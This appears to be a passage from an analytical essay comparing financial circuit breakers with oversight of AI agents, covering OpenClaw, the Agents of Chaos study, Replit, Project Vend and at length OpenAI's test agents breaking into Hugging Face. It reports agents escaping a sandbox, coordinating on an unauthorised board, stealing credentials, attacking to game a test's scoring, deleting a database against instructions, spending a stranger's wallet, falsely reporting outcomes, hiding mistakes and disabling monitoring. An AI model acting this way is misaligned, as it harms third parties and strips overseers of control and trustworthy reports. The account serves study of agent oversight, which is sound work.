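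None of the operators could do much about trading elsewhere. A firm that quotes prices might hold $1 million of ether on one exchange and bet against the same amount on another, so that its gains on one offset its losses on the other. If the second exchange closes the winning bet to cover someone else's shortfall, the firm is left holding ether in a collapsing market and has to sell on the first exchange or stop quoting. According to Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*, BitMEX, an exchange that pioneered auto-deleveraging, blamed this effect for much of the damage to liquidity. The second exchange has protected itself by passing a problem to the first, and its operator can't see that this has happened.

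Firms that wanted to help prices recover also had trouble moving money. Binance's review mentions congested blockchains and sharply rising transaction fees, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* adds that some exchanges' interfaces froze. In the sterling crash, buyers outside the dealers' market stepped in because they had money ready and could see a bargain, but in October 2025 traders whose money was stuck on one exchange could do little about a bargain on another.

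A common circuit breaker would have had time to work. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC, 26 minutes before Hyperliquid began closing profitable traders' positions. But crypto exchanges had no shared rule like the one US stock exchanges adopted after May 2010.

### Would a halt have helped?

In decentralised finance, where smart contracts do the work of exchanges and lenders, the usual argument against halts is that a halt at one venue only separates its price from the price elsewhere. If one exchange pauses ether trading at $4,000 while the price elsewhere falls to $3,500, sellers go to the open venues, and traders can't bring the prices back together by buying there and selling on the paused exchange. When that exchange reopens, its price drops straight to $3,500 and it carries out all the postponed liquidations at once. Its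 customers may have been unable to add collateral during the pause.

October 2025 offers some support for this, because many coins traded far lower on Binance than elsewhere when traders could not move money freely. But congestion caused that, not a deliberate pause. Sterling's flash crash in 2016 is a closer parallel, and there too the harm from CME's pause is plausible but unproven.

People who favour pauses at the level of a protocol, meaning the set of smart contracts behind one service, are mostly thinking of a different kind of accident. In June 2016, a lawyer at a blockchain research group argued, in a post listed in Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016), that smart contracts need escape hatches. One would have helped The DAO because its ether was in one contract. A switch that stopped payments would have ended the drain everywhere, and there was no second DAO whose price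 could diverge. Chitra makes a similar point about Hyperliquid, which introduced emergency safeguards after attacks on some of its smaller markets. He thinks such responses would have been nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange.

Both sides can be right, since a pause works well against a bug in one contract but poorly against a price that many venues share. The harder objection to pause switches is that whoever controls one can freeze honest customers, and so can a thief who steals that control. Supporters of Ethereum Classic would say that such a switch defeats the purpose of using a blockchain.

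Many users have still accepted a partial operator in the form of a stablecoin issuer. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any account from moving their tokens, including the accounts of AI agents that pay in stablecoins. An issuer's freeze reaches further than an exchange's halt in one respect, because it applies at every venue on the blockchain. If The DAO had held such a stablecoin, the issuer could have frozen the attacker's share without the miners' cooperation. But an issuer can freeze only its own token, and a thief who moves quickly can swap that token for ether, which has no issuer.

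## OpenClaw: agents acting across email, code and physical services

An AI agent that runs on OpenClaw depends on several companies, but each can cut off only its own service, much as a stablecoin issuer can freeze only its own token. Often only the agent's owner can stop it outright.

OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps, files and online accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published an early version in November 2025, and the project took its present name at the end of January 2026. By early March about 247,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers share code, had marked it as a favourite. A non-profit foundation now looks after the software, but users run the agents themselves, on their own computers or rented ones.

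### A broken dishwasher

Suppose a café owner messages her agent from her phone, asking it to get the dishwasher repaired by Friday for under $300. A program called the Gateway receives the message on her office laptop. It sends the message, with her standing instructions and notes from earlier conversations, to a language model that another company runs. The model chooses an action, and the Gateway carries it out and sends back the result. The agent looks up repairers with an add-on tool, writes to one of them from the café's mailbox and agrees on a time. The repair firm orders a pump and sends a technician.

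| Stage | Who can stop the task there | Who holds a record | What could link it to the other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café's laptop | The owner | The owner | Time of each action |
| Language model | The company that runs it | That company, for as long as its policy allows | Account and time |
| Add-on tool | The owner, or whoever runs the tool | Whoever runs the tool, if they keep one | Often only the time |
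| Mailbox | The owner or the email service | The email service | Identifier in each email |
| Repair firm | The firm | The firm | The same email identifier, or a job number |

To stop the agent, the café owner quits the app or ends the Gateway process, which is the first step in OpenClaw's emergency instructions, *Operator incident response*. She then replaces the passwords and access keys the agent used and reads its logs, though none of these steps returns the pump. She needs to replace the keys because the Gateway stores them on the laptop. If an add-on tool has copied the key for her mailbox, whoever runs that tool can keep sending email as her even after she shuts the laptop down.

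The owner is responsible for all these steps. OpenClaw's maintainers call her the operator, but she has authority over one agent, not over a shared system. Their guidance is written for one trusted person or team per Gateway, and they warn that the software isn't built to protect people who share a Gateway from each other.

The owner also holds the fullest record of what her agent did. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the Gateway adds the conversation and the agent's tool calls to a database on her machine. Each entry has an identifier and points back to an earlier one, so an investigator with access to the laptop could follow the agent's work step by step. The Gateway also writes daily log files. OpenClaw's *Gateway logging* explains that the Gateway starts a new file when one reaches 100 MB and, by default, keeps at most five old ones.

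This record is a decent audit trail of one agent, but the owner can delete it whenever she likes. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* suggests removing old transcripts she doesn't need, which is sensible for privacy. If the café and the repair firm later disagree about who authorised a $900 pump, though, the best evidence belongs to one side, which may already have deleted it.

Some of these records can be linked. Almost every email carries an identifier that appears in both the sender's copy and the recipient's, so the firm can prove that a message came from the café's account. The identifier doesn't show whether the owner or her agent wrote the message, or which instruction led to it. To find that out, an investigator would have to match the email with the laptop's database by time, and perhaps with the model company's records as well. The flash crash investigators could demand the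 data they needed from several firms, but the café's investigator might need a court order for each company, possibly in several countries.

### Actions without a maximum cost

The café owner set a limit of $300. Suppose the repair firm quotes $280 plus parts for the visit, and the agent replies that this is fine. The agent has committed her to an unknown amount in a message that contains no number. A broker's software can check a share purchase by multiplying price by quantity, but software screening the agent's reply would have to interpret the whole exchange, including the words "plus parts".

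Many agents can operate a web browser or a whole computer. Their clicks are harder still, because a mouse click's only fields are its screen coordinates. A click at the same coordinates might close a window, buy a flight or delete a folder.

Agents increasingly use tools that let them act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 agent tools from public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. He sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something, and estimated how much each kind was used from the download counts of 3,854 servers. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use over that period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer.

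Most of this activity is still programming. Programming tools accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein found that tools that let agents take actions mainly support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a developer may download a tool and never let an agent call it.

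The rise from 6% to 62% in servers with signs of AI authorship also comes from this study and covers only new servers, from January 2025 to February 2026. Across all servers in the sample, the share was 28%. Stein's measure covers tools that people conceived and then built with a coding agent's help, and he treats tools that AI systems conceive and build alone as a future possibility. Even with people involved, if a developer can produce a tool in an afternoon, reviewers will struggle to keep up, and agents will gain abilities faster than anyone can write checks for them.

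Public tool directories can give some early warning of what agents will soon be able to do. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same function into their own products. Stein tested this kind of monitoring with Britain's financial authorities. However, it does not show when an agent has just made a mistake.

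### Email: the wrong person confirmed

The best-documented email accident happened in a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). *Agents of Chaos* set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, memory that lasted between conversations, and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had its own rented virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

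One researcher gave a made-up password to an agent named Ash, which belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed to others that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pressing, Ash offered to reset the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox at Proton, the email service, where Ash's owner could see it. Ash had removed only its own access to email, which the owner had to reinstall by hand.

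Ash asked for confirmation before acting and got it, but from the person making the request instead of the person who would be harmed. A simple rule that only the owner may approve changes to an account would have prevented the accident without any software having to interpret the conversation.

Rules about content were less reliable. Another agent refused to give a researcher a social security number from its owner's mail, but then forwarded the entire email containing it. The same researcher told Ash he was in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Nobody could undo either disclosure if the recipient were hostile. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, but after that only the recipient can delete their copy.

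Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in all, including agents that obeyed strangers, used up computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to each other. In other tests the agents resisted, such as by refusing to help a researcher fake an email's sender. The researchers were looking for failures, so their results can't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenClaw was also new and full of bugs at the time. Most of the agents' actions began with a person's request, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when their owners had told them to work independently.

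### Code: the backup that supposedly didn't exist

Code is easier to check beforehand than email because a programmer can run it on a copy first. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a cruder check, in which an agent can run a command on the owner's real machine only if the owner's policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it. The owner can also require her own approval, or switch the approvals off. A list of permitted commands is a weak safeguard when the harm depends on the target. A delete command, for example, is harmless in a folder of temporary files but disastrous in a customer database.

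Stein notes that agents have already deleted live databases by mistake. In a well-known case in July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a software hosting company. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's account, the agent told him that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

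Ash claimed to have deleted something that still existed, and Replit's agent claimed that something was lost for good when it wasn't. In both cases a company held an independent copy that proved the agent wrong. An exchange never relies on a trading program's report of what it has bought, because the exchange's computers keep the official record. Owners of agents need a similar independent record. A transcript of the agent's messages is not enough, since it will include any false reports.

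Lemkin could undo the damage because Replit had kept a backup. Replit later said it would separate test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments could not touch real data. An OpenClaw user whose agent wipes a folder on her laptop has no such company to turn to, unless she has set up a backup service herself. Restoring data also helps only with deletion, and could not reverse another mistake Stein mentions, in which an agent exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

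### Physical services: a person at the end of the chain

In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment it called Project Vend. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It couldn't do physical work, so staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop. They also played the part of the wholesaler.

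An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal. Others wanted one too, and the agent bought a batch and offered them below cost. It also gave discounts and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and the shop lost money.

Software could easily have caught the loss on the cubes, because both the purchase and the sale had a price. A rule against selling below cost is no more complicated than a broker's check on an order. The agent could raise the price of the next cube within seconds, but undoing a sale would have been harder, because the buyer would have had to agree to return the cube to Anthropic.

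The shop also had a safeguard that emails and code lack. A person had to carry out each delivery, and that person could have asked why an office snack shop needed so much tungsten. Similarly, the technician who finds that the café's dishwasher needs a $900 pump will probably phone before fitting it. This check takes little time and works even if nobody foresaw the mistake. It disappears when the supplier's side is also automatic, for example if a warehouse's software accepts orders by email and ships them overnight. Once the work is done, the remedies are slow and partial. The firm may take back an unused pump, but it can't recover the technician's time.

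### What developers disclose about monitoring and stopping

OpenClaw's code and documentation are public, so anyone can find out how to stop an agent and where its records are. The public information about commercial agents varies more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used commercial agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as they stood on 31 December 2025. It used only public sources and the developers' replies.

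Twenty of the 30 had a documented way for the user to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they could act without supervision. Some business platforms only offered ways to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, like an exchange that could close the market but not suspend one broker.

Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, and six showed only a summary of the agent's reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual tasks. These figures are a better measure of disclosure than of control, because agents may have undocumented features and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

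Outsiders are worse off than users. The index found no documentation that 21 of the agents tell other people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. A site that can't tell agents from customers can't block only the agents, and its logs will be of little help in reconstructing what happened.

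### Companies that can stop part of an agent

The company that runs the language model has the strongest hold over an agent, because without a model the agent can't choose its next action. It can refuse one customer's requests, or withdraw a model and halt every agent that relies on it. It can also see more of a task than any other outside company, because the Gateway sends it the results of the agent's actions for the next step. But an owner can switch to another model. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* used Kimi K2.5, which its developer has published for anyone to download. An owner who runs such a model on their own hardware has no provider that can cut them off.

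A cloud host can switch off the machine an agent runs on. Shapira and colleagues rented all their machines from one company, Fly.io, which could have shut down all six agents at once. The café's agent runs on a laptop, so no cloud host can switch it off.

An email service can suspend a mailbox, and as Ash's case showed, it may hold the only intact copy of a message. But it can't easily tell whether an agent sending 500 emails in an hour is a runaway program or is sending a newsletter. The agent may also keep sending messages elsewhere after its mailbox is suspended. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the messaging tool can by default send across different chat services. Brokers similarly sent their orders elsewhere in May 2010 when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share.

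Add-on tools usually come from a shared directory, whose operator can remove harmful ones. OpenClaw has a marketplace for "skills", which are packages of instructions written by other users. Removing a skill prevents new downloads but doesn't by itself delete copies people have already installed. Reid and colleagues argue that directory operators need to vet tools and quickly tell users when one is withdrawn.

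Each of these companies runs its own service, much as every American share exchange did in 2010. The exchanges later agreed that they would all stop trading a share once its price had moved 10%. No comparable agreement links a model provider, a cloud host and an email service, and they would have trouble choosing a trigger because they have no common measure of what is going wrong. Reid and colleagues also point out that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control, and for the same reason it may not want to police them.

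### Do separate owners keep failures small?

Failures may stay small even without a central operator if agents are only loosely connected. On 6 May 2010, thousands of trading programs were reacting to the same price, so every sale affected all of them. But if the café's agent orders the wrong pump, the mistake doesn't change the information used by an agent with a different owner, instructions and tools.

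A simple model of contagion makes the argument more exact. Let *r* be the average number of further agents to which each faulty agent passes its fault. If *r* is below 1, the chain dies out, and a single fault affects on average:

total agents affected = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose each faulty agent writes to ten others, and one in twenty of them acts on the mistake. Each faulty agent then passes the fault to an average of *r* = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 others, and the fault reaches an average of two agents in total, including the first. If one in five acts on it, *r* is 2 and each round adds twice as many agents as the last, so the tenth round adds 1,024. Independent ownership helps keep *r* low because agents with different owners seldom write to each other and don't all respond in the same way.

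For now, the limited evidence mostly supports this. Reid and colleagues found that few companies have deliberately connected their agents. The agents in the laboratory study waited for people most of the time, and OpenClaw's periodic check runs only every 30 minutes by default, much slower than a trading program. Stein describes the large-scale risks of many agents acting at once as mostly theoretical so far.

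Strangers' agents already meet in some places, though. After Ash wiped its email setup, its owner asked it to post a summary of its day on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Another agent, with no connection to the laboratory, then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. Nothing seems to have come of it, but an accident in one mailbox had prompted an outside agent to act. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that as these agents become more connected, a weakness in one may spread to other agents and services. A common signal could also develop without a market. Reid and colleagues suggest that many agents might act on the same reputation scores, with each agent's behaviour affecting the score that the next one reads.

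A more serious problem for the argument is that agents can fail together without any contact between them. If 10,000 agents use the same tool and its developer releases a faulty update, all 10,000 may go wrong that day even if *r* is zero and they have different owners. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and Stein warns that a flaw in a widely used model would affect every agent built on it. The tools also have a partly common origin. Among servers with signs of AI authorship, 69% involved a single coding agent, Claude Code, so an error it tends to make could appear in many tools from unconnected developers.

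These shared dependencies connect the agents, but they also let some companies and developers stop failures that could hit the most agents at once. The company behind a faulty model can withdraw it, and a developer can replace a bad update to a tool that runs on the developer's own server. In these cases they are something close to an operator, though they can't reverse what the agents have already done. They don't have the same control over popular software that people have copied. If thousands of people have downloaded the same flawed skill, or run the same published model on their own machines, their agents could all make the same mistake, and each owner would have to find and fix it separately.

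## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI owned and ran all the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and could have stopped every one of them. It didn't do so until about a week after the break-in ended, because it didn't know they were responsible. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, knew about the break-in but not whose agents had carried it out.

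OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway, and hundreds of them searched Hugging Face's servers for help with the test, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

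### Two investigations of one break-in

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's announcement, and the later timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

| July 2026 | Event | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First action in the logs that Hugging Face recovered | Neither had noticed anything at Hugging Face |
| 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Neither had noticed |
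| 13 | Last recovered action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder at about this time |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | It did not know whose agents were responsible |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own research systems | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen passwords | The two companies made the link |
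| 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the break-in | The link became public |

A routine request revealed the link. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Two companies' records usually lack a common identifier, but here the stolen credentials served as one.

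Published accounts differ on some details, including the date OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August, gives 16 July, whereas the technical report gives 17 July. OpenAI wrote as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came first, but that alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and the company needed Hugging Face's answer to learn about the rest.

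The complaint also says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, which fits the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's servers. The recovered logs cover almost four and a half days, apparently because they include preparations on other companies' machines. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) mistakenly assigns all 17,600 actions recovered from that longer period to the two and a half days.

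### How 700 agents came to take part

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent started the board on 8 July after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately, and more than 50 agents had posted on it within a few hours. Later, one agent found a way to get private files from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

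In the simple model of contagion, *r*, the number of further agents each faulty agent passes its fault to, must have been well above 1 at this stage. These agents had much more in common than agents with separate owners would. They were working on the same test, and most ran on the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

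The test probably made the incident worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, though giving up would have done no harm.

Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were trying to steal the answers. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators, who could read the agents' recorded reasoning, found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. Many agents already had an answer but thought the scoring might detect how they had got it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scoring didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

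In some of the recorded reasoning, agents questioned whether they had permission. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A person who receives a strange request from a colleague can act as a check, but the colleague on this board was another agent with much the same training and the same reason to continue.

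### Warnings in three different months

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents probing the research network and using the board, but the staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity brought down a shared service on 4 July. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

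Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. The staff who investigated the June alert had enough information to stop the test and apparently had the authority to recommend stopping it. They misjudged what they were seeing, perhaps because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. CME's software had a simpler task in 2010, since it only had to calculate how far a price would fall.

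The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. A person who understood the first alert could have acted within that time, so speed was not the main obstacle. The agents' 17,600 actions averaged fewer than three a minute, whereas HanMag's program made about 270 trades a second.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts through the company's security alerts for signs of a real attack. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response was slower this time.

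### Who could stop which part

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. This shut the agents out of its systems, but they were still running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research machines.

Two other companies could have interfered with the attack. The agents had used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud service, as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform. The agents had also kept files in a user's account on a platform that OpenAI does not name. Modal could presumably have shut down the application, and the other company could presumably have closed the account, but the agents might have found a replacement for either.

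Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and it needed several attempts. On 20 July it blocked the test and cut off the research agents' network access. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found another version of the model, still in light use, and shut that down too. Reaching every copy took nine days from the discovery of the link, although all the copies were inside one company.

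### Small losses, and copies nobody can recall

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took passwords for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging service. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents did propose a change to its private code, but the change never reached a product.

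The damage could have been much worse. Agents with administrator-level control could presumably have deleted or altered other customers' work, and nothing like a broker's limit on orders capped how much they could affect. The loss stayed small largely because the agents were looking for material about their test. With a different task, they might have gone after something more valuable.

Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it couldn't take back the private data. The agents had copied some of that data to public pages on Hugging Face, encrypted in at least one case. The company can delete such pages, but not the copies that someone may already have made. If the copied data includes test answers, the test also becomes less useful, because a later model may have seen them.

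### Whose logs told the story

Hugging Face's own logs recorded what had happened on its servers. While fighting off the intruder, its staff also recovered some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal. They matched the two sets to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Much of this evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face had no standing right to it, whereas regulators have a standing right to an exchange's records.

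Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Models that anyone can download make agents harder to stop, but this one helped Hugging Face reconstruct what the agents had done.

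OpenAI could use its transcripts to explain why the agents had acted, which Hugging Face could only guess. But some of the agents' own records were unreliable.

OpenAI also decided what outsiders would examine. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. Greenblatt adds that the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation. The outside investigators took no payment, and their findings about the agents' behaviour are valuable. But OpenAI itself is the main source on the warnings it missed. After the 2010 crash, by contrast, the CFTC and SEC could demand data from the firms involved and choose which questions to ask.

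### Who paid, and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face had to repair its systems, hire outside specialists and have staff work around the clock. According to PYMNTS, the hacked company pays for the cleanup. The incident also set OpenAI back, including by delaying the training of its most advanced models. No clearing house stood between the two companies to pay first and argue about the money later, as the Korean exchange did for HanMag's counterparties.

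Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Intent would be an obstacle to prosecution, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

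California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead brought a civil case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

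California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $44 million if the court counted all 17,600 recovered actions, but about $200,000 if it counted only the roughly 80 losses of control over agents during testing that OpenAI has reported to the state. Civil penalties like these go to public funds, so they would not repay Hugging Face.

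OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 22 November, Bonta was still accusing OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

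### Minutes, days and months

OpenAI later disclosed a failure that had gone unnoticed for much longer. On 26 June 2026, an agent was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on a test version of Ethereum, where the coins have no monetary value. It needed coins to pay transaction fees, but nobody had given it any. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that the agent checked 362 addresses, found a wallet with enough coins and used them. Its final report to the user did not mention this. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September while reviewing the activity of older models.

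| Case | Start | When someone, or some software, able to stop it recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini futures | Steep fall from about 2:41 p.m., 6 May 2010 | 2:45:28 p.m., by software | About 4.5 minutes |
| Break-in, at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | About 13 July | About 2 days |
| Break-in, at OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days |
| Test wallet | 26 June 2026 | 25 September | 91 days |

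The wallet payment, like the 2016 theft from The DAO, appeared on a public ledger as soon as it happened. Thousands of investors saw The DAO theft as it happened, but nobody was watching a wallet of worthless coins, so the complete record did not speed up detection.

Agents also reached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California alleges in its complaint that agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The article doesn't give a detection date, so the exact delay is unknown. If the agents accessed health data, the case would still be more serious than a payment in worthless coins.

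These delays are not a fair sample, because a review of old records will mainly find failures that went unnoticed for a long time, and an agent that someone stops within a minute may never appear in a public report. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six other cases on 16 September and said they were not meant to show how often such things happen. In one, an agent used an access key without permission and made up figures it couldn't retrieve. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to its task summaries to hide mistakes from users. An owner who relies on an agent's own account of its work would miss such failures.

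According to The Paypers, OpenAI now monitors all of its models' traffic for signs of misbehaviour and alerts security staff if a model gets onto the live internet during a test. That should shorten the delays, provided agents can't interfere with the monitoring. But according to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. HanMag's price limits failed along with the program they were supposed to restrain, whereas a trading program has no access to CME's Stop Logic.

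Identifying the party behind the 2026 break-in took about as long as it had for the 2010 flash crash. The CFTC found the large E-Mini seller within five days of the crash, and OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents seven days after the last recovered action. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in, while the final report on the flash crash took almost five months. The two events differed more in how quickly anyone recognised the failure and stopped it.

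### One owner, and then many

OpenAI's experience is only partial evidence about open agent ecosystems. Reid and colleagues would class the agents inside OpenAI as under singular governance, because one organisation ran them all. The failure became harder to contain when it crossed into another company. The agents were also unusual because they were built for persistence and tested without normal safeguards. OpenAI says the protections in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but METR and Redwood did not check this.

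Agents with 700 different owners would probably have been less likely to attack Hugging Face together, because they would have had different tasks and perhaps no common message board for sharing stolen passwords. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon. Agents with different owners can also already meet in public places such as Moltbook.

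If such agents did attack together, Hugging Face could still defend its own servers, as it did in July. OpenAI shut down its own agents, but these would have many owners. Each owner would have to stop their own agents, and one who ran a downloaded model could refuse. Someone would also have to find all the owners first. In July there was only one, and Hugging Face learned who it was because OpenAI got in touch.

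## Agent payments: card networks and stablecoins

Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were inside its servers. A shop taking a card payment doesn't need to know who its customer is, because the customer's bank does, the card network can reach the bank, and the network's rules determine who pays if something goes wrong. Payments are therefore the part of the agent economy that most resembles an exchange. A payment message has a few fixed fields, such as the amount, the currency and the merchant, so software can check it much as a broker checks an order. Visa and Mastercard can each refuse any payment on their own network, under a rulebook that binds thousands of banks. This arrangement is federated governance in the scheme that Reid and colleagues propose.

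But an agent doesn't have to pay by card. It can also pay in stablecoins, and then most of these parties drop out.

### Buying a chair with a card

Suppose a man asks his AI agent to buy one office chair for up to $250. He uses Agent Pay, a service for purchases by agents that Mastercard announced in April 2025. According to a help page from Eco, a stablecoin company, he first enrols the agent through his bank's app, and the bank requests an "agentic token". This token stands in for his card number and belongs to that one agent. He sets limits of $250 per purchase and $500 a month, and Mastercard says that such limits apply every time the agent acts for him, even for a recurring payment. He also confirms his instruction with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, describes this check as a condition for completing any purchase.

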